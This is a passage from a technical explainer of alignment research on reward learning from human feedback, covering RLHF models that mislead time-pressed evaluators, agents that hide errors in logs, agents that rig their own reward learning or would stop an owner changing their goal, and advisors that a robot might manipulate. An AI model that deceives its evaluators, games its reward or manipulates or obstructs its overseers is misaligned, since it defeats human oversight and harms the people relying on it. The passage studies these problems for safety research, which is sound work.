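*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect with real evaluators who were short of time instead of information. People had three minutes to check a model's answer about a long passage. Before RLHF, they accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers. After RLHF with a reward model built for the task, they accepted 65.1%, although the model's answers were hardly more accurate. On programming tasks, where people had ten minutes, their error rate rose from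 31.3% to 45.7%. The model had learned, among other things, to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests.

### What knowing the evaluator's beliefs restores

A learner that knows what the evaluator believed happened can treat the rating as a judgment of that, rather than of what actually happened. In a 2017 experiment at OpenAI, people watching a video sometimes thought a simulated robot hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of it. A learner that knew they believed this could infer from their approval that grasping the ball is good.

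Even then, for each record, the ratings determine only the average return over the episodes that the evaluator considers possible. Apart from the constant, the true return could still differ from the inferred one in any way that averages to zero for every record and that some reward function on states could produce.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely, the learner can infer from the ratings only that their average value is 11. Both could be worth 11, or success could be worth 21 with errors suppressed and 1 with errors shown. The agent should hide errors if the second interpretation is correct, but the ratings fit both, so even a learner with a perfect model of the evaluator could choose the wrong policy.

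The ambiguity disappears in a second example, where the agent has installed Python and can either stop or try to install NumPy, a numerical library. The installer reports only failures by default, so a log with no error means the agent either succeeded or stopped. Suppose success is worth 5 more than stopping, and an evaluator who sees a log with no error is 90% sure the agent succeeded. The evaluator then rates the log 4.5 above the value of stopping.

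The learner can work out the value of stopping from other logs. A failed NumPy installation with Python differs in value from one without it by the value of Python, and a third log gives the value of doing nothing. The learner can then calculate that the silent log is worth 4.5 more than stopping, so the value of success is 4.5 ÷ 0.9 = 5.

Lang and colleagues simulated four such cases, two with each program. Standard RLHF never learned the best policy. A version that took the evaluator's beliefs into account learned it in three cases. In one of those three, the theory leaves ambiguity, and the researchers attributed the success to luck. In the fourth case, the agent still hid its errors.

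They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred return. An error of ten percentage points has a larger effect when the evaluator thinks success is unlikely. If the learner assumes 80% instead of 90% in the NumPy example, it infers 4.5 ÷ 0.8 = 5.6 instead of 5. If the evaluator thinks success is only 10% likely and the learner assumes 20%, the learner infers 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5, half the true value.

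### Beliefs about features

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an evaluator's belief as a list of features and how strongly the evaluator thinks each is present. The rating is the sum of these strengths, each multiplied by how much the evaluator values the feature. The true return is the same sum with the actual strengths. This avoids describing a belief as a probability for every possible episode, which nobody could write down for a realistic task and which isn't how evaluators think.

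In one example, an evaluator reviews code and cares about security holes, syntax errors, simplicity and whether the code is valid. One piece of valid code contains a security hole that the evaluator misses. If the evaluator also notices no holes in the other pieces, the ratings are consistent with the evaluator placing any value on security holes, including a positive one.

Rating one more piece of valid code, with a hole that the evaluator notices, solves the problem. Suppose this piece gets −7 and the piece with the missed hole gets 3. If the learner knows what the evaluator noticed in each, it can infer that a hole is worth −10 and correct the 3 to −7. More generally, the ratings determine the return if the learner can express the actual features of every possible episode as a weighted combination of the features the evaluator perceived in the rated episodes. Evaluators can therefore make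 mistakes, as long as they notice each kind of problem that matters at least some of the time.

This still requires the learner to know the evaluator's features and beliefs. Lang and Forré relax the requirement by letting the learner use a substitute model that covers the true one, meaning it can reproduce every combination of returns and ratings that the true model allows. If the substitute also leaves no ambiguity, the learner can infer the correct return without knowing the true model.

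A more flexible substitute is more likely to cover the true model, but it can leave more ambiguity. Lang and Forré illustrate this with a hand and a button on a grid of four squares, which the evaluator sees only from below. If the learner assumes that mirror-image and rotated scenes have the same reward, the ratings determine the return. If it allows their rewards to differ, it can't tell from the ratings whether the evaluator prefers a press with the hand above the button or below it.

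For practical use, the paper suggests taking the features from the internal activity of a large AI model. The learner would fit a value for each feature using only the records that evaluators saw, then apply these values to the model's activity on the full episodes. This relies on evidence that such models represent many human concepts linearly. The paper contains no experiments.

### Measuring what evaluators believe

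A learner can't separate an evaluator's beliefs from their values using ratings alone, just as it can't separate an expert's using behaviour alone. If an evaluator rates the silent NumPy log 0.5 above stopping, they might value success at 5 and think it 10% likely, or value it at 1 and think it 50% likely. The learner needs other evidence about what the evaluator thought had happened.

The obvious way to learn what people believe is to ask them, but they need a reason to answer accurately. Wen and colleagues recorded how confident their evaluators were and warn against treating the answers as true probabilities. They paid programmers $9 for a correct judgement made with full confidence, $1 for a wrong one, and $2 for saying they were unsure. A programmer who was 50% sure could therefore expect $5 for claiming full confidence and $2 for saying they were unsure. Other payment rules reward honest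 probabilities, but evaluators would have to give a probability for every feature that matters.

A single belief model may also not fit every evaluator. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), participants used between 4 and 12 levels to rate a simulated agent, and they often gave different ratings to episodes with similar returns. Agents trained on these ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ratings, so such differences don't necessarily ruin training. But the study didn't measure what participants believed, so we can't tell whether they disagreed about what had happened or about what was good. Beliefs may also change during training, since an evaluator who catches an agent hiding an error will probably interpret the next log that shows no errors differently.

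It is also unclear whether an AI model can stand in for an evaluator who sees everything but misunderstands some of it. Lang and Forré suggest instructing the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using a less capable version from earlier in its training. They point out that a model's internal activity can reveal that a statement is false even when the model's answer affirms it. A model told to imitate a confused evaluator might therefore give the same ratings as the evaluator while its internal features still reflected what really happened.

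Another option is to show evaluators more before they rate. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to advise simulated shoppers who couldn't see the products' features. When shoppers rated the advice immediately, satisfaction rose during training, but their benefit from the purchases fell below zero. The assistant had learned to claim, for instance, that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't. When shoppers saw a simulated outcome of their purchase before rating the advice, satisfaction and benefit both rose. A separate study with human participants also favoured this method. The method doesn't require a model of what the shopper believed, but the simulation has to include whatever the shopper would care about later.

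## A learner whose questions affect the answer

Most of the learners described so far infer a reward from the evidence they receive and then choose a policy. Armstrong and colleagues study an agent that learns its reward function while maximising it, so it chooses its evidence as well as interpreting it. If one reward function is easier to satisfy than another, the agent may do best by steering its learning towards the easy one. Unlike an agent that holds a card in front of a camera to change a reading, this agent changes which reward function it will count as its own.

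### From a history to a reward function

Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, proposed an early agent of this kind. It starts out unsure of its utility function, which scores whole histories, and updates its beliefs using what it has done and seen. According to *Value learners & wireheading*, the agent plans by going through every possible future history, weighing each by how likely its next action is to bring that history about, and scoring it with the utility functions it would believe in if that history occurred. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, worked out when such agents have a motive to influence the values they learn.

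A reward-learning process is a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions, given a complete history of actions and observations. Armstrong (2017), in *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning*, notes that such a rule can represent question-and-answer sessions, cooperative learning or learning from people's behaviour. The definition also covers processes that people wouldn't normally call learning, such as a robot adopting whatever goal is written in a note on the fridge door, even if the robot wrote the note itself.

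Armstrong and colleagues define the value of a policy under such a process as

the sum, over all complete histories, of (probability of the history under that policy × the sum, over all reward functions, of (probability of the reward function given the history × total reward it gives the history))

The agent therefore judges a plan by the reward function it will have at the end. It can raise a plan's value by doing better on a given reward function or by ending up with one that is easier to satisfy, and the formula does not distinguish between the two.

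### One rule, three priors

In the main example, a child doesn't know whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent, whose answer settles the matter. Banking is the easier goal, so the banker reward function gives 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1, whichever parent the child asks.

The four candidate environments, BB, BD, DB and DD, are named for the answers the parents would give, with the mother's first. In BD, for example, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child's learning rule is always the same, but its properties depend on the prior.

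| Prior | "Banker" from the mother | "Banker" from the father | Value of asking the mother | Value of asking the father |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BB or DD, 50% each | 50% | 50% | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| All four, 25% each | 50% | 50% | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| BD for certain | 100% | 0% | 10 | 1 |

When the parents are sure to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, meaning it only uncovers something the environment had already fixed. To show this, we have to give each environment its own probabilities for the reward functions. We then average these probabilities, weighting each environment by its posterior, as in the robot's belief about its owner's wishes. The result must match the child's rule after every history. We give the banker reward probability 1 in BB and the doctor reward probability 1 in DD. If either parent says "banker", the posterior of BB is 1, so the average makes the banker reward certain, as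 the rule does. Likewise, the answer "doctor" makes the doctor reward certain under both.

When all four environments are equally likely, no such assignment exists. Let x be the probability of the banker reward in BD. If the mother says "banker", BB and BD remain, with a posterior of 0.5 each, and the rule makes the banker reward certain:

0.5 × (probability of banker in BB) + 0.5 × x = 1

Probabilities can't exceed 1, so x must be 1. If the father says "doctor", BD and DD remain, and the rule excludes the banker reward:

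0.5 × x + 0.5 × (probability of banker in DD) = 0

Now x must be 0, which is a contradiction, so the process is influenceable. In BD the child becomes a banker by asking the mother and a doctor by asking the father, so BD does not determine the career in advance.

Even so, the child can't change the average outcome. The expected reward function is the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by their final probabilities. Here it is half banker and half doctor whichever parent the child asks. A learning process is unriggable if, from every point in every history, the expected reward function is the same for all policies.

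When the child is certain of BD, the process is riggable. Asking the mother produces the banker reward and asking the father produces the doctor reward, so the child can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask, without bribing or misleading anyone.

More generally, the mother says "banker" in BB and BD, and the father says it in BB and DB. The process is unriggable only if BD and DB are equally likely. Otherwise the child gains or loses by asking the mother instead of the father:

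difference in value = 9 × (probability of BD − probability of DB)

### Reversing one's own goal

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin toss decides which side an agent will play in a game of chess. On heads, the agent plays white and gets a reward of 1 if white wins. On tails, it plays black and gets the opposite reward. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides.

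Each reward function has a probability of one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But an agent that swaps them will play white when it wants black to win, and black when it wants white to win. Suppose its opponent is equally strong, and ignore draws. Without the swap, the agent would earn about 0.5 per game by trying to win. With the swap, it can earn nearly 1 by losing on purpose, so it makes the swap.

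The average reward function is the same in both cases, but the agent has changed which reward function goes with which side of the board. Unriggability does not restrict this change.

### How the two properties are related

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. If an agent updates correctly, its expected beliefs about the environment are the same under any policy. So if each environment has its own fixed probabilities for the reward functions, the expected reward function is also the same under any policy.

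Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, they construct an uninfluenceable one that assigns observations the same probabilities and has the same expected reward function after every complete history. Every policy has the same value under both processes, so the same policies are best. The construction may need more candidate environments than the agent started with, but the set of all deterministic environments, in which each sequence of actions always produces the same observations, is large enough.

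For the child with four equally likely environments, the construction assigns these rewards:

- BB: 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor
- BD and DB: 0.5 × banker + 0.5 × doctor
- DD: 1.5 × doctor − 0.5 × banker

If the mother says "banker", the child averages the rewards for BB and BD and gets exactly the banker reward. If the father says "doctor", the child averages the rewards for BD and DD and gets exactly the doctor reward. But the reward function for BB penalizes the child for succeeding as a doctor, which neither parent asked for.

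In the chess game, the extra environments include some where the coin lands differently depending on whether the agent made the swap. The same policies are best under both processes, so the agent still swaps its reward functions under the uninfluenceable one. An uninfluenceable process therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent learns what its designers intended.

*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* replaces the mixed rewards with a ghost that has an opinion about the career. Once the child has chosen a parent, the ghost takes over that parent and gives its own answer. The child sees each answer with the same probability as before, but now has a single fact to learn, the ghost's opinion.

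The two stories differ when the child gets new information. Suppose the child finds the mother's diary, which raises the chance that she would say "banker" to 80%, while the father's chance stays at 50%, independent of hers. BD now has probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and DB has probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Asking the mother is worth 8.2 and asking the father 5.5, so the child can rig the outcome. If the child finds the ghost's diary instead, the chance of hearing "banker" changes equally for both parents. An unriggable but influenceable process therefore depends on a coincidence, in this case that both parents are equally likely to say "banker", and it stays unriggable only if the agent can't learn anything that would make those chances unequal.

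### Accepting a certain loss

A riggable process can lead an agent to choose an option that is worse under every reward function it is considering. Suppose again that the child is certain of BD, but both reward functions now deduct 1 for asking the mother.

| The child asks | By the banker reward | By the doctor reward | Reward function the child ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother | 9 | 0 | Banker |
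| The father | 10 | 1 | Doctor |

Asking the father is better by 1 under either reward function. But the child asks the mother, because it compares the reward of 9 it would get as a banker with the 1 it would get as a doctor.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions makes the best policy incur a guaranteed loss of this kind. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another in a way that preserves weighted averages.

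The example of the child without the penalty illustrates why a riggable process always has such a relabelling. The relabelling replaces the banker reward with a function that gives 1 for asking the mother and 2 for asking the father, and the doctor reward with one that gives −1 for asking the mother and 0 for asking the father. Asking the mother leads to the first function and earns 1, while asking the father leads to the second and earns 0. The child therefore asks the mother, although both functions give 1 more for asking the father. The general proof applies the same construction to any two actions that lead to different expected reward functions.

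When a learning process is riggable, the theorem rules out relying on the learning rule to prevent wasted reward, because whether waste occurs depends on the particular rewards. Some agents with riggable processes waste none. Without the penalty, for example, the child loses no reward by asking the mother, under either reward function.

### Learning what would have happened

Armstrong and colleagues show how to turn any reward-learning process into an uninfluenceable one. The designer picks a default policy, and the agent tries to learn which reward function the original process would have produced if the agent had followed that policy:

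probability of a reward function in an environment = the sum, over all complete histories, of (probability of the history under the default policy in that environment × probability the original process gives the reward function after that history)

The agent's actual policy doesn't appear in this formula, so each environment fixes the answer in advance.

An envelope containing the agent's reward function illustrates the idea. If the agent must maximise the reward function that was in the envelope an hour ago, it can't affect the contents, but if it must maximise whatever the envelope contains an hour from now, it can write its own. The fix is to have the agent maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. It can still put its own note inside, but it learns nothing from that note about what people would have written.

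The child's default policy could be to ask the mother. If the child is certain of BD, it then knows that the banker reward is correct and doesn't need to ask anyone. If the four environments are equally likely, it has to ask the mother, because the father's answer is no longer evidence about the reward.

They also describe an algebraic repair, which makes a process unriggable by adding a correction to the reward functions. Suppose the mother is certain to say "banker", the father is equally likely to give either answer, and the default is again to ask the mother. After the child asks the father, the average reward function must equal the banker reward, so the correction adds half the banker reward and subtracts half the doctor reward. A child who hears "banker" from the father then gets the reward function 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor, and so has a reason to be a bad doctor. The counterfactual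 repair doesn't produce such negative weights.

### The gridworld test

Armstrong and colleagues tested the repair on a small grid. The agent starts with the father one square to its west and the mother two squares to its east. The square to its north contains money, worth 10 under the banker reward function, and the square to its south contains a stethoscope, worth 1 under the doctor reward function. Both functions deduct 0.1 each turn. The episode ends when the agent reaches the money or the stethoscope, or walks into a wall.

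The first parent the agent visits determines its reward function. If it visits neither, it continues to give equal weight to the two possible reward functions. The researchers compared this standard agent with a counterfactual agent whose default policy was to go straight to the mother, and they treated her answer as correct. They ran Q-learning 1,000 times for each set-up. The table shows the values of the best policies.

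| Prior | What the standard agent does | Reward it expects | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BD for certain | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| DD for certain | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four, 25% each | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| BB or DD, 50% each | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

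When the agent is certain of BD, it already knows what the mother will say. The standard agent asks her anyway, because it gets the full banker reward only if her answer is in its history. The trip takes five turns instead of one and wastes 0.4 in reward.

When the agent is certain that it is in DD, it avoids both parents because it knows that either would say "doctor". As long as it hasn't asked, it can count half the value of the money, which is 5, minus 0.1 for the turn. Under the doctor reward, which both parents would have endorsed, it earns nothing from the money and loses 0.1.

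When all four environments are equally likely, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. Half the time the parents agree, and it earns an average of 5.2. The other half, it picks up the wrong object and loses 0.3, so its overall average is 2.45.

This last comparison depends on treating the mother as correct. If the father were correct, the standard agent would earn 5.2 and the agent that asked the mother would earn 2.25. The other two failures don't depend on which parent is correct. Going straight to the money earns more than asking the mother first under both reward functions, and when both parents would say "doctor", an agent that takes the money is wrong by either parent's answer.

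### What the repair requires

The designer has to choose a default policy that would lead to a good answer, because the repair protects whatever answer that policy would produce. *Reward function learning* gives examples of uninfluenceable processes that are useless or worse: never learning anything, asking an infant who answers at random, and finding out what an adult wants and then doing the opposite.

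The agent must also work out what would have happened under a policy it isn't following. In the grid this is easy, because the mother gives the same answer whenever the agent asks. It is harder if the agent must work out what people would have written if they had never switched it on. The agent can't observe that world, so it has to rely on its model of those people, and if the model is wrong, it may confidently pursue the wrong reward.

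Preventing rigging also conflicts with human oversight. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can change while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. Suppose an owner can change a robot's goal from cleaning the kitchen to cleaning the study, and the kitchen is easier to clean. The robot then has a reason to stop the owner from making the change. To avoid this, designers would have to settle a great deal in advance, including exactly what counts as "asking" and as a "parent", and any mistakes would be harder to correct later.

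*Reward function learning* suggests that a compromise might be to allow a little rigging in exchange for human feedback. In the grid, asking the mother takes two more turns than asking the father, which lowers the agent's reward by 0.2. By the formula above, an agent that intends to ask someone will choose her just to improve its chance of hearing "banker" only if BD is more likely than DB by more than 0.2 ÷ 9, or about two percentage points. But if the money were worth 1,000 instead of 10, a difference of about 0.02 percentage points would be enough. Whether a small bias is tolerable therefore depends on how much the agent could gain from it.

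### Would a Bayesian agent rig its learning?

Critics have questioned whether a sensibly designed agent would have this problem. Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, argued that agents using cooperative inverse reinforcement learning would manipulate people into confirming an easy reward. In the comments, Paul Christiano replied that researchers usually model a person's values as fixed before the agent first acts. The person's statements are then evidence about those values, and by Bayes' rule the agent can't expect to push its beliefs in a chosen direction. Christiano could not construct a Bayesian agent that behaved as Armstrong feared unless the designer wrote the updating rule by hand or made the person's values depend on the agent's actions.

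In the parent example, suppose the child treats a parent's answer as evidence about which career is truly right, rather than as final. It starts out believing that the two careers are equally likely to be right and that each parent independently identifies the right one 80% of the time. If the child is certain of BD, it already knows both parents' answers. These are equally strong evidence for opposite careers, so the child's belief in each career is 50% whichever parent it asks, and it can't rig the result by choosing whom to ask.

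This solution depends on a correct model of how people's answers relate to their values. The commenter jessicata gave an example in which an agent thinks there is a 40% chance a person likes heroin. Giving the person heroin is worth 5 if they like it and −5 if they don't. The agent believes the person will report their taste correctly 80% of the time, with or without the drug. Giving the drug has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1 and provides no extra information, so the agent doesn't do it.

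But this agent is wrong about what the person would say after taking heroin. Armstrong was concerned with an agent that correctly predicts the person would ask for more and assumes people always act rationally. It would conclude that people like heroin if someone forces it on them. Christiano and jessicata both found it strange to predict people's behaviour with one model and interpret it with another. Armstrong answered that nobody had yet proposed a decent Bayesian alternative.

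The argument resumed in 2020, when Rohin Shah commented on *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences* and distinguished between two designs. In the first, designers train a controller to score well according to a separate, fixed estimator of people's preferences, and the controller can learn to trick the estimator. The second is an assistance game, the newer name for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A single agent maximises the reward it expects under its prior, and there is one true reward throughout. Shah argued that a policy that rigs its learning can't be optimal in such a game.

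Armstrong replied in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* that a fixed reward can produce the same behaviour. Suppose an operation would help a patient, but a medical agent may operate only with the patient's consent. Its reward function might be

reward = the value of operating if the patient consents, or the value of not operating if the patient refuses

Even an agent that has known this reward function from the start has a reason to press the patient to agree.

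Shah then explained that the claim was only that an optimal policy doesn't rig its learning relative to the game's own prior, although a bad prior can cause harm in other ways. Armstrong agreed that an agent can't rig its learning about facts it can't affect, but pointed out that a riggable process may look like ordinary updating. For example, an agent might start out thinking people are equally likely to want cake or death, and then update on what its programmer says. If the programmer's word settles the question, as the parent's did, the agent can rig the process by influencing the programmer.

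The two sides therefore agree about the mathematics but differ on how easily designers can specify what the agent is supposed to learn about. Christiano's solution requires people to have the relevant values before the conversation starts, and they don't always. In the comments on *Reward function learning*, Armstrong notes that when an AI asks people what they want, they may form new preferences as they answer. We might be happy for an agent to talk someone into trying strawberries, which they come to love, but not to do the same with heroin.

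*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models people whose reward functions change and may depend on what the agent does. In one example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Bob rates the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates later ones at 100. If the system maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings at each step, it converts him, because three steps of conspiracy theories total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. If it uses only Bob's initial reward function, it leaves him alone, unless he is already a conspiracy theorist at the start, in which case it keeps showing him the theories permanently.

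Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing reward functions the agent should maximise. Each either risks giving the agent a reason to influence people in undesirable ways or makes it so cautious that doing nothing is the only acceptable option in many situations.

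## Handing decisions to an advisor when mistakes cannot be undone

Several of the guarantees so far assume that there are no traps. If there are traps, an agent can't safely learn by trying everything. It has to be cautious or get help from someone who knows more.

### Two buttons and no warning

Kosoy (2019) gives a minimal example in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*. A robot has two buttons, A and B, and must press one at every step. In the first candidate environment, each press of A earns 1, but a single press of B breaks the robot, which then earns 0 forever. In the second, the buttons' effects are swapped. Before its first press, the robot sees nothing that would tell it which environment it is in.

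Suppose the robot has 1,000 steps and presses A first with probability p. That press answers the question, but by then the robot is either safe or broken. Its expected regret is:

- in the first environment: 1,000 × (1 − p)
- in the second: 1,000 × p

These add up to 1,000, so the regret is at least 500 in one of the environments, whatever p is. If the wrong button only wasted a step, the robot would lose at most 1. With the trap, a robot with a million steps ahead risks losing 500,000, so running longer doesn't reduce its regret per step.

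According to Kosoy, theorists who don't assume that there are no traps usually divide time into episodes, so that an early disaster doesn't count against later ones. Many algorithms with guarantees proved under these assumptions explore so thoroughly that they eventually enter every trap they encounter. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that agents which are sure to become optimal in the long run must keep trying everything. Every conceivable event, including the agent's own destruction, then either happens eventually or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about.

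Caution can also increase regret. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares agents that choose between two actions, one of which may be a trap. A Bayesian agent did badly when its prior probability for the risky world was wrong. Thompson sampling, acting on a hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior, helped only slightly. An agent that planned for the worst case didn't depend on that prior, but it had much higher regret than the others when the world was fairly safe.

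### An advisor who knows the answer

In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Kosoy proposed letting a robot delegate any step to an advisor. The advisor then chooses the action, and the robot sees the choice. Unlike the advisor, the robot doesn't know the environment or the true reward, and it never sees a reward. This setup is a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and the learning is uninfluenceable because each candidate environment fixes the reward in advance.

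With an advisor who never makes mistakes, the robot can solve the two-button problem by delegating once. If the advisor presses A, the robot knows that A is safe and can press it from then on.

To state a general result, Kosoy defines what it means for a class of candidate environments to be learnable. Let t be the horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter. The discount rate is γ = e^(−1/t), so a horizon of 100 steps gives γ ≈ 0.99. Kosoy scales values to lie between 0 and 1, which makes them weighted averages of the reward per step. A class is learnable if we can choose a policy for each horizon so that, in every environment in the class,

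best possible value − value of the chosen policy → 0 as t grows

The designer picks the horizon first, and the policy may depend on it. Without an advisor, the two-button class is not learnable, because at every horizon the robot loses at least about half the value in one of the environments.

If a class is learnable and countable (its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), a Bayesian agent learns it too, as long as the agent's prior gives every member a nonzero probability. As with decoupled feedback, this is because no other policy has a lower average loss under the prior. If the agent's average loss is at most 0.0001 and the real environment has a prior probability of 1%, the agent's loss there is at most 0.0001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.01.

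### When to act and when to delegate

Kosoy's proof builds an agent for a finite list of N candidate environments, each of which also specifies how the advisor behaves there. The agent works as follows:

1. It starts by giving every environment the same probability.
2. After each step, it updates on what it saw, including the advisor's action if it delegated.
3. It discards any environment whose probability has fallen to t^(−1/3) or below.
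4. For each action, it calculates the expected loss, which is the long-run value that the action gives up compared with the best action, averaged over the remaining environments.
5. If the smallest expected loss is below 1 ÷ (β × t^(1/3)), it takes that action. Otherwise it delegates.

Here β measures how rational the advisor is. In every situation, each action must satisfy

probability of the action ≤ e^(−β × value it gives up) × probability of the advisor's most likely action

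The advisor's most likely action must therefore be optimal, and other actions become exponentially less likely the more harm they do. Kosoy proves that any countable class of candidate environments is learnable with such an advisor if β grows faster than t^(2/3). If the real environment is in the class, the robot then does almost as well as possible at long horizons.

In one of Kosoy's examples, the first of three actions springs a trap, the second wastes a step and the third earns a reward of 1. If t = 1,000,000 and β = 100,000, the advisor is at most e^(−100,000) times as likely to spring the trap as to take the useful action, because the trap loses all future value. Wasting a step loses only about a millionth of that value, so the advisor can be up to e^(−0.1), or about 0.90, times as likely to waste a step as to take the useful action.

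This advisor could waste 47.5% of its steps, and a robot that always delegated would waste just as many. But after 10,000 delegated steps, the robot should have seen the useful action about 500 more times than the wasteful one. Chance typically changes that lead by only about 100. The robot can then take the useful action itself for the rest of the million steps.

### Where the exponent comes from

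A comment on the post explains the exponent of 2/3 by balancing two losses. Suppose the robot acts alone whenever its expected loss is below 1 ÷ (β × t^(1/x)), with x still to be chosen.

The first loss comes from acting alone. The agent loses less than the threshold on each of the roughly t steps that matter, for a total of about t^(1−1/x) ÷ β.

The second loss comes from the advisor's mistakes. The advisor takes an action that gives up a value of L with probability at most e^(−βL). The average loss from that action is at most L × e^(−βL), which never exceeds 1 ÷ (eβ). Each delegated step therefore loses, on average, at most an amount on the order of 1/β.

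The robot delegates only when every action looks too risky on average. The advisor must then behave differently in different candidate environments, so its choice at each delegated step gives the robot information at least on the order of t^(−2/x). The robot's initial uncertainty is only ln N, so it delegates at most about t^(2/x) times. The total loss from delegating is about t^(2/x) ÷ β.

A lower threshold reduces the first loss but increases the second. The two losses grow at the same rate when 1 − 1/x = 2/x, which gives x = 3. Both are then about t^(2/3) ÷ β, so they shrink to zero only if β grows faster than t^(2/3). In the example with a million steps, each loss is 10,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.1 if we ignore constants. With β = 10,000, each would be 1, which is the whole value.

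For three actions and six candidate environments, the proof allows about 323 × t^(2/3) delegations over t steps. This is more than t until t reaches about 34 million, so over shorter horizons the agent could delegate at every step and stay within the limit.

### Why the advisor can be imperfect

One commenter objected that an advisor who sometimes errs has some chance of walking into a trap, so the regret must grow in proportion to the horizon. The objection is correct for a fixed advisor. If the advisor has a 1% chance of losing all the value, the robot loses 1% of it on average, however long the horizon.

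Kosoy replied that the theorem lets the advisor change with the horizon. The chance of entering a trap must fall to zero as the horizon grows, because a trap then destroys more reward. But the advisor can become more careless about small mistakes, since each wasted step is a smaller part of a longer future.

Some ordinary advisors are more rational than the theorem requires. For example, if the reward depends only on the latest action and observation, and the advisor favours actions with a higher immediate reward, then the advisor's β grows in proportion to t. But an advisor who looks only at the next reward would not notice a trap that takes effect later.

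### When the advisor becomes corrupt

An advisor can stop being reliable. Someone might sabotage the connection, the robot might manipulate the advisor, or another person might take the advisor's place. Kosoy calls each of these "corruption" and assumes nothing about the advisor's behaviour afterwards.

The model makes up for this with two strong assumptions about what happens before corruption. First, corruption must be avoidable, meaning that some policy keeps nearly all the value and, with probability approaching 1, prevents corruption for much longer than the horizon. Second, the uncorrupted advisor must act as if corruption would make the robot follow the worst possible policy forever.

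Suppose the robot can earn 0.9 per step and the worst policy earns 0. By the time someone tricks the owner, the robot may know enough to carry on alone and lose nothing. The owner must still treat being tricked as a loss of the full 0.9 per step. Kosoy considers this requirement much too strong in general.

Another commenter pointed out that calling an event avoidable, as defined here, means very little when the event does no lasting harm. Suppose a brick will hit the robot on its second step unless the robot dodges, and a robot that is hit loses one step's reward. The hit is avoidable by the definition, yet a robot that is hit every time still gets almost the best possible value over a long horizon. So does a robot that briefly manipulates its owner and loses almost no reward by doing so. If the owner minds being manipulated, the true reward has to include a large enough penalty for it.

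Kosoy's *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL* later replaced the definition. In the simplest version, the robot can corrupt the advisor only by taking an action that the advisor would never take. The new definition also covers partial corruption, where the advisor's judgement gets worse by a limited amount, as long as the advisor was sufficiently reluctant to take the actions that led to it. The condition on β is the same.

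### An advisor who is also unsure

No real advisor knows the environment completely, so Kosoy extends the result to advisors who have only beliefs about it. These beliefs must be calibrated under the robot's prior, meaning that things the advisor considers 90% likely are true 90% of the time.

Suppose the robot's owner is 90% sure that button A is safe. Given that belief, the best policy is to press A, which has an expected value of 0.9. Kosoy proves that the robot's value, averaged over the owner's beliefs, approaches the best value that anyone could achieve with those beliefs. Without the owner, the robot could expect only 0.5. But if owners who are 90% sure are right only half the time, the robot will average 0.5 even though it expects 0.9.

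A second corollary applies when the advisor's doubts don't involve traps that could prevent learning. If the environments the advisor considers possible form a learnable class, the robot approaches the best possible value in the real environment. For example, the owner may not know which of two safe routes to the kitchen is quicker, but the robot can try both.

Kosoy argues that designers can't reasonably ask for more than this, since their knowledge limits what they can guarantee. The method would let the robot benefit from the designers' knowledge without requiring them to write it all into a prior.

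### A merely sane advisor

The advisor needs less skill if the robot can see its rewards. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) requires only that the advisor never enters a trap and takes a nearly optimal action with at least some fixed probability. The rest of the time, the advisor may choose any safe action, even a useless one.

The 2019 paper gives a full algorithm for a finite list of MDPs. The robot draws one candidate from its posterior and follows the best policy for that candidate for a while before drawing again. Before taking an action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action in the current state according to every remaining candidate, and delegates to the advisor if not. The robot doesn't need to have seen the advisor in exactly that state. For example, it may vacuum a certain rug without asking if, according to every remaining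 candidate, the owner might vacuum it.

The weaker assumption about the advisor leads to a weaker guarantee. Over n steps, the limit on regret grows as n^(3/4) instead of n^(2/3). For a million steps, ignoring constants, the limit is about 32,000 instead of 10,000. The number of delegations grows only as n^(1/4), which is about 32 for a million steps.

Suppose there are ten candidates and four actions, and the advisor takes the best action at least 10% of the time. Even if we set the formula's unspecified constant to 1 and assume that mistakes outside traps do no lasting harm, the horizon must exceed 300 billion steps before the limit on regret falls to a tenth of the total reward.

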